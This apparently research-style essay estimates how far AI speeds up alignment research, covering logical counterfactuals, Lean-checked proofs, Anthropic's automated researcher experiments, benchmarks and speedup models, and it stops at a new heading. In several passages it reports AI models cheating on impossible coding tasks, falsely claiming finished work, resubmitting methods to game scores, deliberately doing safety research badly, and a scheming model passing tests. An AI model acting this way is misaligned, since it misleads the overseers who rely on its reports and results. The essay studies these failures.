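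One of their concerns is how people combine evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues aims of its own. The company runs three tests, which a harmless model always passes and a scheming one passes 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so after three passes the company can lower its estimate from 50% to about 0.8%. But if a scheming model that recognises one of the tests will recognise them all, it passes all three 20% of the time, and the estimate should fall only to about 17%. The individual results are the same in both cases, so rerunning the tests wouldn't reveal that the company had wrongly assumed they were independent.

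### A worked case: logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if something mathematically impossible were true, such as 7 being even. Alignment theorists need such statements because an AI agent is a program, and what a fixed program does with a given input is a mathematical fact. To compare its options, the agent has to consider what would follow if that fact were different.

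Suppose a program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its code leads it to take the $10. To explain why this was the right choice, we want to say that if it had taken the $5, it would have got only $5. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Since the program doesn't take the $5, the statement "if it takes the $5, it gets $5" is true, but so is "if it takes the $5, it gets $1 million". In a useful theory of counterfactuals, the first statement would be true and the second false.

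Three requirements for such a theory look reasonable:

1. Whatever we suppose is true within the supposition.
2. Anything we can prove from what is true within the supposition is also true there.
3. The supposition contains no contradiction.

At this point the problem becomes mathematical, and a prover would soon show that no theory can meet all three requirements. The first requires that the program take the $5 within the supposition. But we can prove from its code that it doesn't take the $5, and the second requires that this also be true within the supposition. The supposition then contains a contradiction, which the third rules out.

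One of the requirements has to be dropped, and logic alone can't determine which. Dropping the second, the obvious candidate, lets in useless theories. In one of them, when we suppose a false statement, that statement is true within the supposition and nothing else is. A proof assistant could confirm that this theory meets the other two requirements, but the program couldn't use the theory to work out how much money it would have. Pixton's requests for "a good formula" carry the same risk.

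A harder choice arises when the program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each can cooperate or defect. They get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. If we assume the copy would choose whatever the program chooses, cooperating earns $3 and defecting earns $1. If we hold the copy's choice fixed, defecting always earns more. Theorists can turn either rule for comparing the options into axioms and have a theorem prover derive the consequences, but they still have to decide which rule an agent should use.

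A contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 online discussion, gives logical counterfactuals as an example of an ill-defined problem. The contributor argues that these objects don't exist, so even listing the properties they need requires philosophical progress. That seems right, although in the example above a proof also helped by showing that the list of properties had to change. Philosophical and mathematical work can alternate, and each round is shorter when proofs are quick to produce.

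### How better provers could help

One argument for optimism is that safety research depends more on theory than capabilities research does. Developers can make a model more capable by trying many changes and keeping whatever works. An alignment method for a very powerful system may have to work the first time, so a proof that covers untested situations is especially valuable. If alignment turns out to be hard, guarantees matter more, and AI has recently made them much easier to produce. The argument holds only if someone can state a guarantee that is both provable and relevant to real systems.

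People are trying to supply such statements. In the same discussion, a mathematician announced a public collection of alignment problems for other mathematicians to work on. It began as a survey paper, and during that work Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. Another contributor recommended the research agenda of Resolution, the nonprofit that formalized Hironaka's theorem. With enough well-posed problems, alignment theorists could use AI much as OpenAI did in October, although problems that a model generates in bulk may be less worthwhile than those mathematicians have chosen to pose.

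One contributor recalls that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, described alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem and tried to separate out parts that mathematicians could work on. It later mostly gave up on finishing this work in time. The institute had no AI provers, so its experience doesn't show that the same approach would fail now. But if its main difficulty was finding the right problems, better provers would have helped only a little.

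The most direct evidence for optimism is *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), in which Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, describes two months of work, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Demski and a collaborator, Anson Berns, took a criterion for when one person should defer to another's judgement and restated it in terms of logical induction, a mathematical model of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. They then looked for arrangements that meet the criterion or provably fail it. Demski says that Claude had passed "some sort of tipping point", making it possible to keep making progress.

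This alignment question became mathematical enough for an AI prover to help, but it also depends on unfinished philosophy. One weakness Demski lists is that the model "2-boxes", a term from Newcomb's problem, in which someone has already predicted your choice and set the prizes accordingly. An agent that two-boxes treats the prediction as fixed, just as the second rule above holds the copy's choice fixed. If that is the wrong way to reason about counterfactuals, the theorems will still be true but may describe the wrong kind of agent.

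Carlsmith's optimism doesn't depend on turning alignment into mathematics. He would first automate empirical research, where experiments provide feedback, and use a great deal of it to improve methods for judging conceptual work. For example, researchers could train models on easy questions and test them on harder ones that people can still check, which would give some evidence about how far to trust the models on questions nobody can check. He also noted in April 2025 that the best models were already better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But he remained most worried about evaluating conceptual work, and a method that works on checkable questions could still fail on the rest.

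### Convincing but empty arguments

Sceptics have made several different complaints about AI in alignment theory, and later models have answered some of them better than others.

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (February 2025), Demski complained that models were useful only as a sounding board. When he asked for a solution to a technical problem, he got a plausible-looking proof that assumed its conclusion in one of the steps. Newer models' mistakes were harder to spot. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a little while, and the holes in o1's proofs took longer to find. He thought training was making models more convincing faster than it was making them more truthful.

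Formal verification has largely answered the complaint about false proofs. In a footnote, Demski had already suggested asking the model for a version that a computer can check, and counting it as a failure if the model can't produce one. In 2026 he asked Claude to verify everything in Lean. Judgement was still needed to tell whether the Lean matched the written claims. Demski relied on asking AI about this, and had not read the Lean code or even the formal theorem statements. These AI checks turned up big gaps several times, and he expected that there were more.

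Even if the match were perfect, the written mathematics might not capture the intuition behind it, and the intuition might be wrong about the world. Demski observes that an impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the subject. Now anyone can ask AI for one, and if the proof doesn't work, the AI can add an assumption that makes it work. Lean checks that the conclusion follows, but not that the assumption is reasonable. Demski couldn't confidently say that AI had sped up the project, partly because he still had to work through the results himself.

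John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, made a broader argument shortly before Demski's 2025 post, which quotes him at length. Wentworth thinks disaster is most likely to happen because an early AI system produces a solution to alignment that looks fine but doesn't work, and the company, believing it has solved the problem, builds a much more powerful system.

One reader objected that an AI system that produces such poor work shouldn't be able to build a more powerful system either. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether proposed improvements raise performance and discard those that don't, but they can't test the long-term effects on safety as quickly. The same system could therefore help developers improve capabilities while misleading them about alignment. It is harder to answer the reader's further objection that people already believe bad alignment arguments without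 any help from AI.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why AI could still make this worse. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Models also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models from early 2026 still misreported their work when they couldn't do a task. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These tasks were deliberately extreme, and people could check the answers. Wentworth's concern is about questions whose answers people can't check, and better proofs don't address it.

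Other researchers complained that the models were weak at anything new. In early 2026, someone replying to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* said that Claude Code was good at running simple experiments but was otherwise "mostly Google Search Plus Plus". Demski's experience with a later model suggests that this assessment soon became too pessimistic about theorem proving, but it is less clear that models improved as much at suggesting what to prove.

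The researcher who writes as TsviBT is more pessimistic, saying in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to solving the problem. TsviBT thinks progress requires people who can leave a question unresolved for years while they rebuild the ideas around it, and doubts that anyone can just point mathematicians at the parts that matter, but admits this may be a delusion. If TsviBT is right, the hardest parts of alignment can't yet be put on a list of problems for an AI model, and success on such lists is little evidence about those parts.

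Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, argued in 2026 that AI's mathematical results were all "conceptually stale", including the Navier-Stokes proof. On this view, models laboriously assemble known pieces but don't produce new ideas, and training on checkable answers won't necessarily change that. A reader suggested testing for new ideas by how easily experts can follow a proof. The reader said that even experts must slowly learn new ways of thinking to follow mathematicians' great work, while an expert with the right background can follow AI's proofs at once.

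Ruthenis described the results so far as counterexamples and similar constructions. Counterexamples were a small minority in djbinder's count, so that description no longer fits. The broader complaint is harder to settle. AI can evidently combine existing tools in ways that experts didn't foresee, as in the October proofs that impressed Sauer and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But in each case people had stated the goal in advance, which nobody has done for the attempt to define a logical counterfactual.

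### What the mathematical record can tell us

The evidence from mathematics applies to particular tasks within alignment theory, and a single project may include all of them.

| Task in alignment theory | Example | Closest evidence from mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Proving or refuting a precise claim | Whether three requirements for counterfactuals are compatible | AI success rates and costs on open problems |
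| Checking a long proof | Demski's results on trust | The falling cost of formalization |
| Exploring a definition | What each rule implies for a program that meets its copy | Odlyzko's experiments with Macsyma |
| Choosing a definition | Which of those rules an agent should use | Pixton's search for a good formula |
| Judging a whole safety argument | How far three passed tests should reduce concern | None |

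The evidence is strongest for the first two tasks. A precise claim about logical inductors is a mathematical claim, and a prover doesn't need to know why alignment researchers care about it. But OpenAI's 5.9% success rate may not carry over to agent foundations, which has a smaller literature than number theory. Many of its questions are also about what arbitrary programs will do, which is unusually intractable. On the other hand, its open problems have had far less attention, so more of the easy ones may remain unsolved.

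The record supports a real but hard-to-measure gain from using computers to explore definitions. Much as Macsyma helped Odlyzko, a modern prover could save an alignment theorist from developing an inconsistent theory. For example, it could find the contradiction in the three requirements above before anyone built a theory of agents on them.

The comparison becomes weak when researchers have to choose a definition. Pixton's 15% is the closest figure, because his work includes open-ended questions. But mathematicians can often recognise a good definition by the theorems it makes possible. An alignment theorist also has to know whether the definition describes AI systems that may not exist yet, and it can fail to do so even if it leads to beautiful theorems.

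Mathematics offers almost no guidance on judging a whole safety argument. The nearest equivalent is refereeing, but a referee can accept a theorem after finding every step of its proof correct. A reviewer who has confirmed every test result in a safety case still has to decide how much the tests have in common and what they did not measure.

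## What speedups have alignment researchers seen so far?

Alignment researchers have published very few figures for how much AI speeds up their work, and there seems to be no controlled trial. The clearest estimate for partly conceptual research is a forecast of a 1.5 to 2 times speedup, from someone who had expected 3 to 5 times two months earlier. One researcher in mathematical alignment theory has described which tasks he gives to AI but hasn't estimated the speedup. AI agents have done best on problems where they can raise a benchmark score, beating the ideas of experienced people within hours.

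### Why Braun halved his estimate

On 29 June 2025, Dan Braun posted *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*. Braun works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. His team was developing parameter decomposition, which tries to split a neural network's internal numbers into parts that each do one job. He described this work as a mix of conceptual and empirical, but more conceptual than most safety research.

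A year earlier, Braun had thought that AI might make safety research two or three times faster, but that a tenfold speedup would require systems capable enough to pose a high risk of taking over. He now believed he had overlooked how much time researchers spend on tasks that a moderately capable agent could do. Even if AI models stopped improving, he thought another 6 to 12 months of work on tools could make his research 3 to 5 times faster than it had been a year before. He estimated the speedup over the latest month or two at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times.

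Most of his team's time had gone into repeating the same steps:

1. Try the current method on toy models, which are small and quick to train, using many combinations of settings.
2. Study the measurements and graphs to see what might be going wrong.
3. Either try more settings or change the method itself.

Braun expected agents to save the most time by trying more settings. The runs took less than an hour and the measurements were fairly concrete, so many agents could each go through a few rounds and pass the most interesting results to a person. He thought changing the method was too hard for the models of the time, although one of their suggestions might give a researcher an idea.

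Two months later he cut the forecast to between 1.5 and 2. He stood by the higher figure for the earlier work, but the team had since moved from toy models to real ones. Runs now took more than three hours, the measurements were less clear, and the researchers had to think harder about which versions to try.

This lowers the speedup even if the agents are as good as before. Suppose, for example, that they do the routine work 20 times faster and don't help with anything else.

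| Hours for one round | Toy model, by hand | Toy model, with agents | Real model, by hand | Real model, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for training | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Setting up runs and reading results | 7 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Deciding what to try | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 3.35 | 14.5 | 7.85 |

The speedup is 3.0 for the toy model and 1.8 for the real one. The agents save 6.65 hours in both cases, but the real model needs more waiting and more thought. Unclear measurements reduce the speedup, because a person has to interpret some of the results. If a person has to do 1.5 of the seven routine hours, the speedup drops to about 1.6.

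Braun blamed his first estimate on generalising too far from his previous 6 to 12 months of work. Other researchers could easily make the same mistake, especially if they write about AI just after a project that suited it. One reader doubted that agents could easily take over the tedious work. They had already built a setup that gave quick feedback, and expected to gain more from improving it than from delegating to agents. If that is common, ordinary engineering could provide some of the speedup that Braun expected from AI.

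### What Demski handed over and what he kept

Abram Demski's research is closer to mathematics. When he wrote a theoretical paper with Claude's help in 2025, he used the model more for autocomplete than for conversation. He wrote several drafts and kept the earlier ones in the model's context so it had a good chance of predicting what came next.

He gave the model the more obvious mathematical gruntwork, including many of the formulas, and wrote most of the prose himself. He used it when the next step seemed obvious enough for it to get right, or when he was stuck, though then mostly as a sounding board.

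Demski also had AI search and organise his notes. This let him record a rough idea and trust that he would see it again, which he found a great relief. Claude 3.7, the first version he found useful for this, tended to turn an unusual idea into a more common one that resembled it. The result was still good enough to remind him what he had written, but this tendency would be a serious fault in a model that had to develop a new concept by itself.

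By his 2026 project on trust, Demski was also delegating whole proofs to AI, but he still had to work through the results himself and couldn't confirm a speedup.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest reported successes come from experiments in which AI agents did the research themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents look for better ways to train a strong AI model using a weaker one as its teacher. The agents were scored on the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0% means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 100% means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

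Two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, AI agents had recovered 97%, which cost about $18,000. The speedup is unknown because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 97%. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the effect disappeared when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models. Anthropic also acknowledged that the problem was unusually well suited to automation.

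A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, and tested them. Each test took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

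Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3 of a possible 0.4, or 75%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, found by multiplying n of them together and taking the nth root, so they couldn't neglect any of the benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

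They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. In all ten cases the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for their ideas. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. If all five agents ran throughout, the model use cost about $130, excluding computing for the training runs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

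The size of the agents' lead over humans depends on which human result is used. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six people's ideas closed an average of 20%. But that 20% represents a typical human idea, not the best one. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human method, which must therefore have closed roughly 60% to 70%.

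Even that comparison favours the agents. Their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while people submitted only about four ideas for each failure and couldn't revise them after seeing a score. Much of the difference may come from the feedback rather than better ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct. Dividing eight hours by 6.4 to get a speedup of 1.25 would be meaningless, because the agents spent those hours improving their methods through repeated experiments.

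Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. They caution that this "does not test whether human ideas help", because the agents read the same literature in both groups. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique. When the team removed the literature review from a run on that problem, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this was a single trial. The experiment suggests that an idea an expert spent eight hours on adds little to what experts have already published.

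### The work people did before the agents started

By Cotton-Barratt's definitions, the August experiment was empirical research. People had already defined deception as stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false, and had written tests for it. Cotton-Barratt counts designing such tests as conceptual work. Nobody asked the agents whether a model can also deceive by leaving out an important fact. The test design mattered, since the gains did not generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve.

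The experiment therefore can't show how well agents would choose what to measure or notice a danger that has no benchmark. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later version limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

Chen and colleagues also tried a setting closer to real development. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The agent's version closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the agent had been optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in other ways.

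Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow for a reason much like Braun's. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs one after another, but only one two-day run.

### Tests of safety research

No widely used benchmark covers safety research as a whole. Existing benchmarks, such as AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench, cover only particular kinds of work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, posted by the blogger frmsaul on 22 November 2026, proposes a broader one. AISafetyResearchBench would combine many "number-go-up" tasks, in Carlsmith's phrase, such as finding a model's hidden behaviour or making a model harder to trick.

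A broad benchmark could show researchers which tasks to delegate and encourage companies to compete on safety research. It might also reveal a model that deliberately does this work badly, as frmsaul notes OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing. But under the proposal, people would still have to identify the threats, design new measures and interpret surprising results. A model could do very well on AISafetyResearchBench without being able to do any of these.

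General tests of professional work are starting to include alignment. It is one of the 11 fields covered by the 206 tasks in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). But high benchmark scores don't guarantee good everyday research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

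### Can models judge a philosophical argument?

Conceptual research is harder to test because there is often no agreed answer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether a model can recognise a good objection. Experts can often agree that a particular argument against utilitarianism is weak, even if they never agree on whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory.

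One of their examples is an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection, that the first premise already contains an "ought", fails because the premise only reports what she believes. A better objection is that the second premise makes a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the bad objection overall ratings between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the good one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

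In these early tests, letting models reason before answering didn't usually improve their ratings, although models trained to reason had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine an expanded version of this test with two others:

| Test | What a model has to do | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
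| LMCA | Rate 1,461 arguments as experts do | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Give consistent answers, such as never rating "A and B" likelier than A | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer 407 questions about decisions that involve predictions or copies of itself | 20% | 100 |

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Its ceiling is about 85 because the experts don't agree perfectly. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Top scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

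Models do best on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right. These questions have correct answers, and the index leaves out another 130 that ask about a model's attitudes to decision theory. The index therefore tests whether a model can work out what each rule implies when a program meets its copy, but not whether it can choose the better rule. Checkable answers don't guarantee high scores. A program can detect inconsistent probabilities, but the best models still score well below the ceiling on ACCoRD.

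The index is the closest thing to a test of conceptual research quality, but it measures how well models judge arguments and doesn't test whether they can produce new ideas. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments in LMCA, and most have no second rater, so the score depends heavily on one person's judgement. A model might also score well by recognising style, because in the original dataset the team's long objections were almost always strong and the AI-written ones were disproportionately weak. Nobody has shown how many hours a higher score would save an alignment researcher.

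### What a score is worth

Fast, clear feedback helps AI in mathematics too. AlphaEvolve could improve constructions that a program could score, and AI provers can learn from whether Lean accepts their proofs. Pixton, whose questions are often open-ended, estimates his gain at no more than 15%.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether it was done correctly, as with a proof, and fuzzy if they can't. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and then judge how much that reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. Making that judgement is a fuzzy task even when the measurement is a number.

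A high score is therefore weaker evidence of progress in alignment than a checked proof is in mathematics. A theorem that Lean has accepted stays true when someone uses it in a larger project, but the method that scored 97% in April didn't work on Anthropic's production models. Benchmark scores can also vary by luck, whereas Lean rejects a faulty proof every time it is submitted. In the August experiment, monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score.

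## How large a speedup should we forecast for conceptual alignment research?

While people still choose the questions and form the concepts, a speedup of about 1.7 is a reasonable guess for conceptual alignment research. Even perfect tools for everything else would raise it only to about 2.8. If AI takes over the conceptual work as well, that limit disappears, and a simple model of many AI researchers working in parallel gives about 6. That model depends on a number nobody seems to have measured for this kind of research.

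Both figures are illustrations. There seems to be no published record of how alignment theorists divide their time, so the working week below is invented. It still helps identify which assumptions matter most.

### A theorist's week

Suppose a theorist works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them choosing questions and forming concepts, such as deciding what should count as an agent. The other 24 go to computation, reading, writing and proving. AI speeds up each kind of work by a different factor.

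| Work | Share of the week | Hours without AI | Speedup | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 10% | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Reading | 15% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Writing | 20% | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Proving | 15% | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Choosing questions and forming concepts | 40% | 16 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Total | 100% | 40 | 1.7 | 22.9 |

Computation contributes little by itself. As in the first section's example, making only that part 20 times faster would give a speedup of 1.1.

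The factors are guesses, but Pixton's and Demski's experiences suggest rough sizes. Models find papers quickly, but Pixton doesn't trust their summaries, so the theorist still has to read the papers. Demski wrote most of his own prose in 2025. The factor for proving is only 3, even though AI systems can settle open problems overnight, because Demski still had to work through his results himself. The factor of 1.1 for conceptual work allows for the times when AI quickly shows that a definition contradicts itself.

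Better provers would raise the speedup only modestly. If proofs took no time, it would rise from 1.7 to 1.9. If AI instead made the conceptual work 1.5 times faster, it would rise to 2.1. Even if computation, reading, writing and proving all took no time, the 16 hours of conceptual work would remain, and the speedup would be 40/16, or 2.5. Doing that conceptual work 1.1 times faster as well would raise it to about 2.8.

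The forecast depends heavily on the 40% share. The next table varies that share, while the other kinds of work keep the same proportions to one another and conceptual work stays 1.1 times faster.

| Share spent on questions and concepts | Speedup with the factors above | Speedup if all other work took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

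The two mathematicians' estimates suggest that 1.7 is on the high side. If these factors are right, someone who gained only 50%, as dynomight estimates, would have to spend 57% of the week on conceptual work, and someone who gained only 15%, as Pixton estimates, would have to spend 93%. Pixton may spend that much, since he says his own understanding is the main bottleneck, but if he doesn't, the factors are too high.

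The factor for reading is particularly doubtful. In an interview with Epoch AI after the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, Daniel Litt doubted that better literature search raised productivity by more than a percent or two. Suppose searching takes one of the six reading hours, and AI makes only the searching three times faster. This saves 40 minutes a week, or 1.7%, which fits Litt's estimate. The overall speedup then drops from 1.7 to 1.5.

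A theorist who changes the mix of work could gain more. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption that Kwa applied to Anthropic's programmers, the same factors give a speedup of 2.1, because extra proofs and calculations partly make up for a shortage of concepts. A reader of Kwa's note objected that people may be able to test more product ideas but find good ones only about as often as before. Alignment theory could easily have the same problem, with many more theorems about definitions that turn out not to matter.

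### When AI also does the conceptual work

Now suppose that AI can form concepts as well as a good theorist, and that a company runs many copies of it. Economists often model research with the formula

rate of progress ∝ Lᵖ

where L is the amount of research labour and p is a power. If p were 1, a hundred times the labour would bring a hundred times the progress. Most modellers choose a power below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some ideas have to wait for others. At p = 0.4, a hundred times the labour gives 100^0.4, or about 6.3 times the progress.

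Ideas may also get harder to find as a field advances. In the standard version of the model, this slows a large group and a small one equally. If each group stays the same size, the larger one still reaches any given point 6.3 times sooner.

The value of p is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a median of 0.3 for research on AI software, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6. They get 0.3 by multiplying 0.6 by 0.5. The 0.6 accounts for parallel researchers getting in one another's way, and they write that they are "not aware of good evidence" for it. They use 0.5 because they attribute half of software progress to thinking and the rest to computing power for experiments. Conceptual research needs few experiments, so the 0.5 hardly applies. On their assumptions, p for alignment theory would be closer to 0.6.

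| Power | Speedup from 100 times the labour | Where the power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.0 | Davidson and Houlden's lower limit |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | Their median for AI software |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | The example above |
| 0.6 | 15.8 | Their upper limit, and their median without the need for experiments |

We can't be certain that the power is below 1. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, borrow a central estimate of 1.40 for AI software from another paper, and say they use it only for illustration. At that power, a hundred times the labour would bring 631 times the progress. That would require each new researcher to make the others more productive. This can happen in a small field where people build on one another's ideas, but it is hard to believe that it would continue through a hundredfold increase in labour.

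Copies of one model may duplicate one another's work more than people do, and copies that all have the same idea contribute little more than one copy would. Litt told Epoch AI that the few leading models varied much less in approach than mathematicians did and tended to solve the same problems. In August, Anthropic's agents similarly built nearly all their methods against sycophancy on one published technique.

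Thinking faster avoids this problem. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their formula, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times faster and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times faster, which multiply to about 15. In a field without experiments, thinking 30 times as fast would by itself make progress 30 times faster.

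However, Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses the work so that people can understand it or make sure it is safe. This is a reasonable simplification for asking how fast AI software could advance, but in alignment research people need those pauses. Suppose AI does the research 6.3 times faster, but people still have to judge the results, and that judging takes as long as 20% of the old job. The speedup is then

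1 / (0.2 + 0.8/6.3) ≈ 3.1

and it can never exceed 5, however many copies the company runs. If every copy also produces arguments that someone has to read, more copies could even slow the work down.

### Telling the models apart

People still do much of the work that limits the time-budget estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents handle increasingly complex tasks, but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could work on alignment.

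The history of mathematical software supports the time-budget estimate only as long as AI remains a similar kind of tool. Macsyma and Lean never chose a line of attack. Appel and Haken's program came closest, finding cleverer strategies than they would have tried, but it did so within a search they had designed. Current models make much larger choices.

In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt placed the models of the time on a continuum with earlier tools. If AI had stopped improving then, he would have expected mathematics to grow about as fast as before. That was a sensible judgement about those models, but within a year it was no longer a good guide because AI had kept improving. Litt thought the main obstacle was that models couldn't do any task that takes a person six months. Once they could do software projects of that length, he said, he would not be surprised to see them do high-quality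 mathematical research too.

Choosing how to attack the Riemann hypothesis is different from deciding whether it is worth proving. Mathematicians agreed long ago that it is. Alignment theorists often still have to decide which problems are worth solving. The old reference class has therefore failed for solving stated problems, but there is much less evidence that it has failed for choosing them.

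Several kinds of evidence would help to show which model applies:

- Records of working hours. If theorists who used to spend 40% of their time on conceptual work start getting results four times faster, AI must be doing much of that work too.
- Blind comparisons of research questions. Experts could rate questions from AI and from theorists without knowing which were which, then check a year later which ones other researchers had built on.
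- Experiments with different numbers of agents. If ten times as many agents produce 2.5 times as much good work, the power is 0.4. If they produce twice as much, it is 0.3.

The experiment with different numbers of agents would be hard to interpret, because someone has to decide what counts as good work. Suppose a judge mistakes one weak argument in 50 for a strong one. If a hundred agents each wrote one weak argument, about two would still pass. A company that kept only those two would seem to be making progress.

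### The record of past forecasts

Recent forecasts about AI progress have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, as things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

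Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but still too low. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

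Almost nobody foresaw the results in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems until about 2054. It did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Litt was also cautious in his interview, discussing the possibility that AI would resolve "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year.

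This record is a reason to expect AI to take over conceptual work sooner than seems likely, but not a good reason to raise the estimate of 1.7 by much. Forecasters were most wrong about benchmarks and stated problems, which matter mainly for the parts of the week that AI already speeds up. Speeding up those parts further can't raise the overall speedup beyond about 2.8. Only faster conceptual work can do that, and none of these forecasts covered it.

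Predictions about the wider effects of AI were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd forecast that AI would assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, and thinks this could still be right. People who estimate their own speedup have often overestimated it. Braun halved his forecast within two months, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

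Todd's comparison also covers only one short period, and many of the forecasting errors in it have the same cause. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, and it did. Forecasters who assumed a return to the older trend were therefore wrong about many benchmarks at once. Todd corrected for this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards, so a further correction to a forecast made now could overshoot.

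### What others have forecast

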